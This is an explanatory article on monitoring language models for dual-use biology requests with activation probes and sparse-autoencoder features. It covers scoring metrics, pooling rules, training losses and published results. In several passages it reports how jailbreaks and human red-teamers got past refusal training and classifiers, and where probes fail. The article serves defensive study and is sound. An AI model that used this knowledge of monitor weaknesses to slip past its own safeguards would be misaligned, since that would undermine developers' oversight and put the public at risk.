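# Using a language model's internal activations to detect dual-use biology requests

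## What is a dual-use biology request, and where can a monitor look for one?

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge or work that serves medicine or research but could also help someone cause serious harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, contain much of this knowledge. Their developers want to help doctors, students and biologists use it without helping anyone build a biological weapon. One common safeguard is a monitor, an automated check that scores each conversation for danger and can block the reply. Most monitors are text classifiers, which are separate models that check the text of the prompt, the reply or both. A newer kind checks the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it processes the conversation. The model produces these numbers anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation, and some developers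 now run both kinds of monitor together.

### Why biology is hard to police

The synthetic biology that produces new medicines can also make ordinary organisms more dangerous, according to the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to protect people against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, was developed after scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure drop sharply. A chemist on that project and someone planning a poisoning could ask an identically worded question about the same toxin.

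Intent separates legitimate requests from harmful ones, and a prompt carries little evidence of it. Anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher, and even being a real scientist does not prove that a request is harmless. Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked them. Many researchers do not recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), so an honest user may not know why a monitor stopped them.

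### Who draws the lines

Because intent is hard to establish, developers mostly sort requests by what they ask for. Explaining a lab result or teaching school biology is clearly benign, while helping someone make or use a biological weapon is clearly harmful. Dual-use content lies between them, and Anthropic puts virology, toxicology and molecular design there. A developer also has to decide how much benign content near the border to block. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that its monitor blocks even though they are very likely harmless. From launch until Anthropic rewrote the rules in August 2026, the margin for its Fable 5 model covered almost all of biology.

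Nothing in nature marks these borders. A developer writes them down as policy, and policies differ. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried to settle the question by expert agreement. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, each of which needed consensus approval, and sorted them into tiers:

- The narrowest tier covers topics that bear on catastrophe, such as acquiring dangerous pathogens. General users should get no answer.
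- A middle tier covers dual-use research such as general methods of virus engineering, which the team would open to verified researchers.
- The broadest tier holds ordinary biology, plus harmless questions that sit close to the border. A model should always answer these.

The team then tested 52 models on the prompts. Of the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers, the most permissive model refused 5.6% and the strictest 96.4%. Only ten prompts drew a consistent refusal from every model. Some of that spread surely comes from weak safeguards rather than considered policy, so the spread alone is a poor measure of disagreement. Changes over time are harder to explain that way. Between a first run in May 2026 and a second in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on these prompts rose by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15, though the biology had not changed.

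Governments also change where they draw the line. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a two-year-old policy and moved from a list-based approach to a judgement of risk. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious consequences for society could follow. Purely computational work, including the design of novel agents on a computer, mostly falls outside the prohibition. Anthropic, by contrast, does not make its most capable model available for molecular design. A funding rule and a product safeguard serve different purposes and need not match, but a biologist who deals with both faces different restrictions from each.

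### One request, followed through a model

A pharmacology student might ask a language model how snake venom lowers blood pressure. The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The lists at each layer are called activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process to write the reply one token at a time.

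A monitor can look in three places along this path. The first is the prompt text. A text classifier can run on the prompt before the model computes anything, so it can stop a request before any of the answer appears. However, it can't take the answer into account. The student's question might lead to a paragraph on enzymes or to a purification protocol, and only the protocol would be a concern.

A monitor can also look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works through a compute estimate for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 of these numbers per token at each layer. That makes about 188,000 numbers per token, or nearly four million for a twenty-token question. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned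 weight and adds the results to get a score. The hope is that a model able to answer a question about toxins must compute something about toxins along the way, however the user phrased the question.

Individual activations rarely have an obvious meaning, but a probe can use them anyway. A feature-based monitor first runs the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that might respond to text about venoms or another to text about dosing. The monitor then classifies the request from the list of active features, which a human reviewer can also inspect.

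The last place a monitor can look is the reply text. A text classifier can score the reply as the model writes it and stop it partway. The reply is much better evidence than what was available earlier because it is the material the user would receive, but some of it may already have appeared on the user's screen. A reply can also seem harmless without the question that led to it, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompt and reply with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with its prompt.

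A model produces activations for the tokens in its reply as well as those in the prompt, so a probe can keep scoring as the model writes. A probe needs access to those activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it, and it is trained on that model's activations. A text classifier, by contrast, can monitor any model whose text it is given.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor scores ten requests from 0 to 1. Five harmful requests get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Five harmless ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The monitor flags any request that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags four of the five harmful requests, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the true positive rate to 60% and the false positive rate to zero.

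AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate the two groups before anyone picks a threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one:

AUROC = P(score of harmful request > score of harmless request)

The ten requests form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 22 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. A perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would average 0.5.

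A probe with a good AUROC may still lack a usable threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes on several families of models and found that they separated harmful from harmless requests about as well on a model's successors as on the model itself. But a threshold chosen on one dataset failed on another, and in an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

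A monitor with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests in a million. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags are mistakes. Developers therefore often report the refusal rate on production traffic, which is the share of all real user requests that the monitor blocks, rightly or wrongly. In this example it is 1.01%, nearly the same as the false positive rate, because so few requests are harmful.

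Choosing a monitor's threshold requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to cyberattacks. Designers of a biology monitor also have to choose these weights.

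Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts in a test that get a harmful answer without being flagged. It measures the whole system, including the guarded model. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 attempts and the model declines 12 of the other 20, the attack success rate is 8%.

### Refusal training and the other safeguards

Developers already train their models to decline harmful requests by showing them examples of good refusals and rewarding the replies that people prefer. A monitor is still needed because this training can be defeated by jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer what its safeguards should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested jailbreaks on ten questions about chemical weapons. Against a Claude model with refusal training alone, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Fewer than 5% succeeded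 after the team added text classifiers.

The 86% was measured only on prompts that had worked on a version of the model without refusal training. On a second sample, drawn from prompts by human attackers, the attack success rate was about 16% with no safeguards, largely because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, and classifiers on the prompt and reply lowered it to 0.5%. In both tests, refusal training did rather little against people trying to get around it. More of the same training did not look promising either. In early experiments, the benefits of fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

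The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. A weapons project has many steps, and a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional leak helps much less than a method that works reliably.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Refusal training and monitoring are two of the safeguards it lists.

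| Function | What developers do | A limit the brief names |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filter hazardous biology out of the training data, or try to remove it afterwards | The same knowledge supports vaccine work, and models may recover what developers removed |
| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse | Further training can undo it, and jailbreaks get past it |
| Detection and intervention | Classify prompts and replies; watch accounts over time | False alarms block legitimate science |
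| Access control | Verify users; release a model in stages | Checks add friction and raise privacy concerns |
| Supporting ecosystem mitigations | Share information and tools with others, such as firms that screen DNA orders | No law required such screening when the brief appeared |

The brief also sorts safeguards by whether they apply to the model itself, the system around it, or society at large. Refusal training changes the model. A monitor is part of the surrounding system, so a developer can retrain the monitor in response to a new attack without changing the model. All the monitors in the 2025 brief work from text or patterns of use, but probes would belong in the same row of the table. The Forum's main advice is to combine several imperfect safeguards that fail for different reasons. A probe may suit that purpose well, since it uses the model's internal activations as input, while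 a text classifier uses text.

### The 2025 baseline

Researchers compare later monitors against the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. The training data for these classifiers is based on a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. A language model without refusal training generates prompts and replies for each category, which are then paraphrased and translated to produce more examples. The team fine-tunes two language models on this data. One scores the prompt, and the other scores the reply again at every token, so the system can stop the reply once its score passes the threshold. Including training data generated from the list of permitted content improved robustness by over 40%, because it taught the classifiers to distinguish permitted content from blocked content.

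The system is known for two sets of results, each from a different version. The first version was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, too many for it to be practical to deploy.

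The second version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The team set the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while capping the false positive rate on several collections of harmless prompts at between 0.5% and 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It needed 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. In a check of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, it cut off 1.17% too late.

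Later work quotes the 0.38% and the 23.7% as the baseline, usually without mentioning that both describe a monitor that covered only chemical weapons and that the human attackers never faced. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, which includes biology, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, which is probably the fairer baseline for biology. Averages over all traffic also hide higher false positive rates on advanced science questions. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

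Sharma and colleagues pointed out that their synthetic data could be used to train probes just as well as to train text classifiers. They left open whether methods based on a model's internals could, on their own, be as robust as text classifiers.

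## How does a probe turn activations into a decision?

A probe scores each token separately and then combines the scores into one decision about the conversation. Scoring a token takes one line of arithmetic, but combining the scores is harder, and probe designs differ mostly in how they do it.

### Scoring one token

The simplest probe is linear: it takes a weighted sum of the token's activations and adds one more learned number, the bias. With x for the list of activations, w for the list of weights and b for the bias, the token's score is

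z = w · x + b

The score can be any number, so the probe passes it through the sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A p of 0.88 need not mean an 88% chance that the text is harmful, because probes can be imperfectly calibrated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found this in its probes for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious damage.

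To train a probe, a developer gathers conversations labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the guarded model and records the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The loss for a harmless example is about 0.05 when the probe gives it a p of 0.05, but 3.0 when p is 0.95, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

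The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a token's activations lie along it. A linear probe therefore works only if the guarded model represents the difference between harmful and harmless text along some direction. Developers can relax this requirement by putting a small neural network in front of the weights, as Kramár and colleagues did with two layers of width 100. Linear probes are tiny compared with language models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes two probes trained for a model with seven billion parameters, one with 3,584 weights and the other with 100,352.

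### From many scores to one verdict

A conversation about biology can run to thousands of tokens, each with its own score, but the developer has to make a single decision about whether to stop it. Some rule has to pool the scores. Take two six-token texts with the scores below, and a monitor that flags any text whose pooled score is above 1:

- Text A: −2, −2, 4, −2, −2, −2
- Text B: −2, −2, 2, 2, 2, −2

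Text A could be a student's harmless question that names a toxin. Text B has a run of moderately suspicious tokens, as a short harmful passage might. The monitor should flag only B.

The obvious rule is to take the mean over all T tokens:

mean score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T

That gives −1 for A and 0 for B, so the monitor flags neither. In B, the harmless tokens around the suspicious run cancel it out, and longer harmless text makes this worse. Mean pooling can therefore miss a single dangerous request inside a long prompt. It does well when the evidence runs through the whole conversation. It was among the three best rules in the high-stakes tests, where McKenzie and colleagues thought the right label often depended on every token.

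Taking the maximum instead gives 4 for A and 2 for B, so the monitor flags both. Harmless text can no longer dilute the score of a harmful passage, but one odd token can cause a false alarm. The McKenzie team's best probe had a milder form of this problem even though it averaged over tokens. It classified a message about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the team deleted the word "emergency".

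A rolling mean is a compromise. It averages the scores in a window of M consecutive tokens, slides the window along the text, and takes the highest average it finds:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

final score = the largest z̄_t

With a window of three tokens, the highest average in A is 0, because every window that contains the 4 also contains two scores of −2. In B, one window contains all three 2s and averages 2, so the monitor correctly flags only B. This works because harmful text usually produces several suspicious tokens in a row. But a spike of 10 in place of the 4 would still push A over the threshold. The window length is also a guess about how long harmful passages are. McKenzie and colleagues used 40 tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, got its best results at around 16, and much shorter and much longer windows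 did worse.

To compute a rolling mean while the model writes, the system has to keep the last M scores in memory. An exponential moving average, or EMA, needs only one stored number, which it updates at each token:

EMA_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · EMA_(t−1), starting from EMA_0 = 0

The constant α sets how quickly old scores lose weight. For the two example texts, an α of 0.5 gives maximum values of 1.25 and 1.56, so the monitor flags both. An α of 0.4 gives 0.83 and 1.29, so it flags only text B.

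In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared two pooling rules for a probe on prompts about biological weapons. They trained the probe on each prompt's mean activation, then ran it once on the mean and once on each token. For the token-by-token version, they took an exponential moving average (EMA) of the probe's probabilities, rather than its raw scores, and used the highest value. The probe did worse than the smallest text classifier in the comparison when run on the mean, but better than the second smallest with the EMA. Both versions had the same weights, so the whole improvement came from the pooling rule.

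A probe can also avoid pooling by using only the last token, whose activations can draw on everything before it. This consistently performed poorly in the high-stakes tests. It worked much better for Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who first appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The question makes the guarded model more likely to gather the relevant evidence in the last token's activations. This "suffix probe" roughly matched the EMA probe, but the model has to process the extra question each time.

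### Learning which tokens matter

The pooling rules so far are fixed in advance. An attention probe learns during training how much each token should count. It has two lists of weights, q and v. The first determines a token's share of the attention and the second determines how harmful it looks:

a_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ_s e^(q · x_s)

final score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t)

The shares a_t add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. If a sentence describes a toxin's history, a trained probe might give more weight to the words around the toxin's name than to the name itself. The two lists can also conflict. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, v gave a worrying word a high score, but q put most of the attention on milder words nearby, and the probe missed the danger.

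An attention probe may look unsuited to monitoring a reply in progress, because each new token changes every earlier token's share. Kramár and colleagues showed that there is no need to recompute them. If Z is the running total of the exponentials, the new average is

new average = old average + β · (v · x_new − old average), with β = e^(q · x_new) / Z_new

This is an exponential moving average whose α varies from token to token. The system has to store only two numbers for each pair of q and v, however long the conversation gets.

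The remaining weakness is length. In a very long prompt, many thousands of harmless tokens each take a small share of the attention, and together they can outweigh a harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues, who were building probes against cyberattacks, proposed MultiMax to deal with this. MultiMax drops the weighted average. It has several lists v₁, v₂ and so on, called heads, finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results:

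final score = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

Here y_t is the token's activations after they pass through the small network. Extra harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but each one adds a chance of a falsely high score, and in the team's tests the MultiMax probes raised many false alarms on long harmless prompts.

The design that the team finally selected applies attention only within short windows. For each window of ten tokens it computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores, and then it takes the highest window:

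window score = Σ a_j (v · y_j) / Σ a_j, summing over the ten tokens in the window

final score = the largest window score

The attention weights can reduce the influence of an alarming but irrelevant word, and averaging within the window reduces it further. Taking the maximum across windows keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage. This "max of rolling means" attention probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 3.53% for the ordinary attention probe, 5.35% for MultiMax and 6.18% for a linear probe with mean pooling. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best on validation data, but this selection helped far less than the choice of design.

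Some of the linear probe's deficit probably comes from the training setup, which the team had tuned for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, the team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81, whereas logistic regression, essentially the same kind of probe, had reached 0.94 in earlier work. The ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other on those datasets, where the test data resembled the training data, so the newer designs seem to help mainly under distribution shift.

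The team also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs. The best one took maxima over tokens, much as MultiMax does, and its test error of 2.53% was statistically indistinguishable from that of the hand-designed probe. The similar results from two such different searches suggest that refining pooling rules of this kind may not reduce error much further, at least for a probe on one layer.

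### Training on labels for whole conversations

Labels also cause problems during training, because each one describes a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations in the training data open with the pharmacology student's question about snake venom. One goes on to explain which enzyme the venom affects, so it is labeled harmless. The other goes on to something the developer wants to block, so it is labeled harmful. The opening has the same activations in both, since a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. If the developer trains the probe to predict the conversation's label at every token, the loss is lowest when the probe gives the opening a p of 0.5, even though the question itself is harmless.

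Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by changing how much each position counts. They smooth the scores with a 16-token rolling mean, compute the cross-entropy loss (CE) at each position t against the conversation's label y, and take a weighted sum:

loss = Σ_t u_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with u_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s / τ)

Positions with high scores get nearly all the weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weighting favors them. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when τ is very large, all positions count equally. The team set τ to 1.

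For example, suppose a harmful conversation has ten smoothed scores, eight of −3 in its harmless opening and two of +3 after it turns harmful. With equal weights, the loss is 2.45, almost all of it from the opening, so training would wrongly push the opening's scores up. With softmax weights, the opening gets about 1% of the weight and the loss is 0.08, so the probe can keep treating the opening as harmless.

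A harmless conversation might have nine scores of −3 and one of +3. Equal weights give a loss of 0.35. Softmax weights put 98% of the weight on the high score and give a loss of 2.98. This penalty is severe, but it matches how the monitor works in use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

The team tested the smoothing and the weighting by removing one or both. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had sought information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. The team set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The attack success rate was highest with neither smoothing nor weighting, lower with either one, and lowest with both. The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far.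 One likely reason is that such a loss sends its training signal through only one position at a time. These results come from a fixed set of old attacks that nobody had developed against this probe.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this loss still depends too heavily on keywords. Because the softmax concentrates on the most suspicious window, a few technical terms can settle the verdict, and professional biologists use those terms all day. Their alternative averages the K highest windows, with K set to 8:

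final score = (sum of the K largest z̄_t) / K

Training also penalizes the probe when the suspicious windows in a harmless conversation have widely differing scores, which discourages isolated spikes. Harmful conversations are exempt because harmful material can be scattered across them, such as when a follow-up question comes long after the original request. Extending the penalty to harmful conversations made the probes worse.

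At a 1% false positive rate, the new method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than the earlier kind of probe. The gains look less dramatic in a breakdown on chemistry data, where the team used log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. On one Llama model, averaging the top windows raised this score from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%. Repeated training runs on that model varied by two or three points, so its gain could be noise, but the gains on two other models were larger than the variation.

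The formula also doesn't fully match the idea behind it. Each window covers 16 tokens and overlaps its neighbours, so one extreme token appears in 16 windows, and eight high windows can all come from the same word. The team reports that performance still drops in conversations dense with technical vocabulary.

### Which activations to use

A developer also has to choose which layers' activations to train the probe on. A language model's early layers mostly process surface features of the text, and its last layers prepare the next-token prediction, so developers often pick a layer near the middle. McKenzie and colleagues compared the layers of an 80-layer Llama model by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly fell. Kramár and colleagues simply used the middle layer.

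Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead joined the activations from every layer into one long list. On the weapons test set described above, the all-layer probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse. This makes sense if different layers carry different evidence, since a linear probe can combine evidence from all of them.

Kramár and colleagues advise saving activations to disk once, so that each new probe design can train on them quickly. But when a probe uses every layer of a model with dozens of layers, the files become so large that loading them takes longer than computing the activations again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore recompute the activations during training, and train several probes on each fresh batch to make up for the extra computation.

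A probe can also use more than one set of numbers from each layer. Most probes use the residual stream, the running list that each layer adds to. He and colleagues tried the two components of each layer that add to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block is a small network that processes each token by itself. On biology data, the better of the two beat the residual stream by 1.5 to 3.6 points of log-space AUROC, depending on the model. On chemistry data, the MLP block beat it by 6.6 to 12 points. These gains are larger than those the team got from its new pooling rule, and they only require training the probe on a different set of numbers. The better block varies with the model and the subject, so a developer would have to test both.

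### Where the labels come from

Real requests for help with biological weapons are rare, and few developers would want to collect thousands of them, so the training data is mostly synthetic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts that Claude models wrote from a constitution. Half were requests for information about biological weapons, and half were harmless.

The labels used to train a probe can be hard (harmful or harmless) or soft. Soft labels are scores from a larger classifier, such as 0.8, and indicate which cases are borderline. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, but hard labels worked about as well. Training on more than about a quarter of the available data did not improve the probe.

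Language models that write synthetic data tend to use words that give away the correct label. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results contained such telltale words. The researchers instead had it invent situations first, then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. Even so, phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused the finished probe to make errors. Wu and Wei went further and built minimal pairs, in which a harmful request and a harmless one share almost every word. These pairs are much closer to the problem in dual-use biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may use the same vocabulary.

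### How many examples a probe needs

Published estimates of how many examples are needed to train a probe range from a handful to many thousands. The most optimistic comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They tested whether a developer who has plenty of normal data but only a few cases of some bad behaviour can still train a probe. They used spam emails and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will state something it does not believe. For each task, they trained probes on one to ten positive examples. One group of probes also got all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK), while the other got only as many negatives as positives.

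Among the five best probe types, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC advantage nearly disappeared.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as finding twice as many real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

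This result is encouraging for biology because developers have plenty of harmless conversations to use as negatives. The paper's other evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the team kept only examples that the model already classified correctly. When they applied the email probes to spam text messages, the extra negatives lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by about three percentage points. A biology monitor always faces a similar shift, because developers can't train it on future requests.

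The variety of the training examples may matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for detecting high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples. Most probes for detecting replies that could injure someone stopped improving at 110 to 350, and probes that checked whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed at least 350.

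Within any one kind of conversation, all three types of probe made half of their total gain from about ten examples. When trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others, the high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.98, the harmful-reply probe 0.86, and the instruction-following probe 0.80. A developer could run the same test on biology by training a probe only on virology requests and testing it on toxicology requests. If the probe does poorly, the training data needs examples from each field.

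Wu and Wei give the most sobering numbers. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and measured error as 1 − AUROC, so that guessing scores 0.5. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe with D labels, the error roughly follows

error = E + (0.5 − E) · B / (B + D√N)

E is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and it falls as models grow. B is a constant for each model family. For all-layer probes trained on Qwen2.5 models to judge whether statements were true, E was about 0.15 · N^(−0.22) and B was 3,400. With seven billion parameters and 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32, or an AUROC of only 0.68. With 100,000 labels, the AUROC is about 0.90. Probes on larger models need far fewer labels. The probe on the smallest model (half a billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance,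 while the probe on the largest (72 billion) needed 240.

Much of the gap between these numbers and the optimistic ones comes from the data. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets, a probe came close to its best performance with only 32 labels, because the words alone were enough to identify the answer. Minimal pairs remove that shortcut. None of the three studies tested biology, but requests near the border of dual-use biology resemble minimal pairs more than they resemble spam. A developer should therefore probably plan for thousands of labels rather than dozens.

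The choice of design also depends on the number of labels. In every model family that Wu and Wei tested, a probe on the last token of a single layer came close to its best performance with fewer labels than the all-layer probe needed to approach its own. With many labels, the all-layer probe performed better. A developer with only a few dozen examples of a newly discovered kind of misuse might do better to start with the single-layer probe and switch later.

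## Do interpretable features work better than raw activations?

In most comparisons, a well-designed probe on raw activations catches harmful requests at least as well as a classifier built on interpretable features. Features make it easier to see what a classifier has learned, which is valuable in biology because so much of the training data is synthetic.

### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a token's activations x into a much longer list of features f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

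f = g(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to bring the rebuilt x̂ as close to x as possible. The function g makes the features sparse. One version, TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The network therefore has to represent each token with a few entries from its dictionary, and researchers hope each entry will come to stand for one recurring concept. Training requires no labels. Afterwards, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, or have a language model do it.

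The dictionaries can be very large. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI built one for GPT-4o with 512,000 features, 64 of which were active at each token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

Every token gets its own list of features, so a monitor still has to pool them. It can use the features at the last token, or it can take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which is known as max pooling. Suppose the pharmacology student's question activates a venom feature at 5 on the word "venom" and a blood-pressure feature at 4 on the final word. Last-token pooling gives the classifier values of 0 and 4, and max pooling gives it 5 and 4. The classifier is then a linear probe on the pooled list F:

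score = w · F + b, with F_j = max_t f_(t,j)

Some of the probes described earlier score each token and then take the maximum score. This classifier takes each feature's maximum across tokens before applying the weights, so it can combine a feature from the first sentence with one from the last.

Max pooling suits features because a feature stays at zero unless something activates it, so its highest value shows whether a concept came up at all. The highest value of a single raw activation doesn't show this. Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made feature-based probes much better and raw-activation probes worse.

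Half a million inputs are far too many for a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled examples, so developers often keep only the features whose average value differs most between the harmful and harmless examples. Tillman and Mossing kept 1,000, although ten were enough for competitive results in detecting harassment when they had plenty of training data.

### Anthropic's test on bioweapons prompts

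In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared features with raw activations on prompts about biological weapons. They called their results preliminary. They used a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of one million features for Sonnet. For each model, they trained one linear classifier on features and another on raw activations, both from the middle layer. All the training prompts were synthetic. The test prompts came from several synthetic sets and one human-written set.

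On the small model, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or perhaps slightly better. On Sonnet, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on the human-written one. Real users write their own prompts, so the human-written set is probably the better guide, though a small lead on one dataset is weak evidence that raw activations work better.

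The team suspected that max pooling was part of the problem. It gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as last-token pooling does, which creates many more chances to learn quirks of synthetic text. Last-token pooling did better on the human-written prompts.

The text used to train the sparse autoencoder also mattered. Specialised biology is rare in general text, so the team added a large share of synthetic text about biology to get more precise biology features. This improved the results on every test set except, again, the human-written one, so some of the gain may have come from learning the style of synthetic prompts rather than the biology.

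The team also looked at the residual, x − x̂, the part of the activations that the features fail to rebuild. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding a score from the residual closed the gap. A classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on features or raw activations, so a reviewer who reads only the list of active features misses usable evidence. The team did not pursue this result, but suggested that the training penalty shrinks the features' values and leaves a trace of each feature in the residual.

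A developer who cares most about readability could use a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about which features are active. One simplified tree used three features, one for mentions of dangerous pathogens and two for hazardous ways of handling them. Trees built on features beat trees built on raw activations, but both did worse than the linear classifiers. Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be the better choice where performance matters most. The one clear advantage of features in detection was on translated and encoded prompts.

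### The shortcut that features exposed

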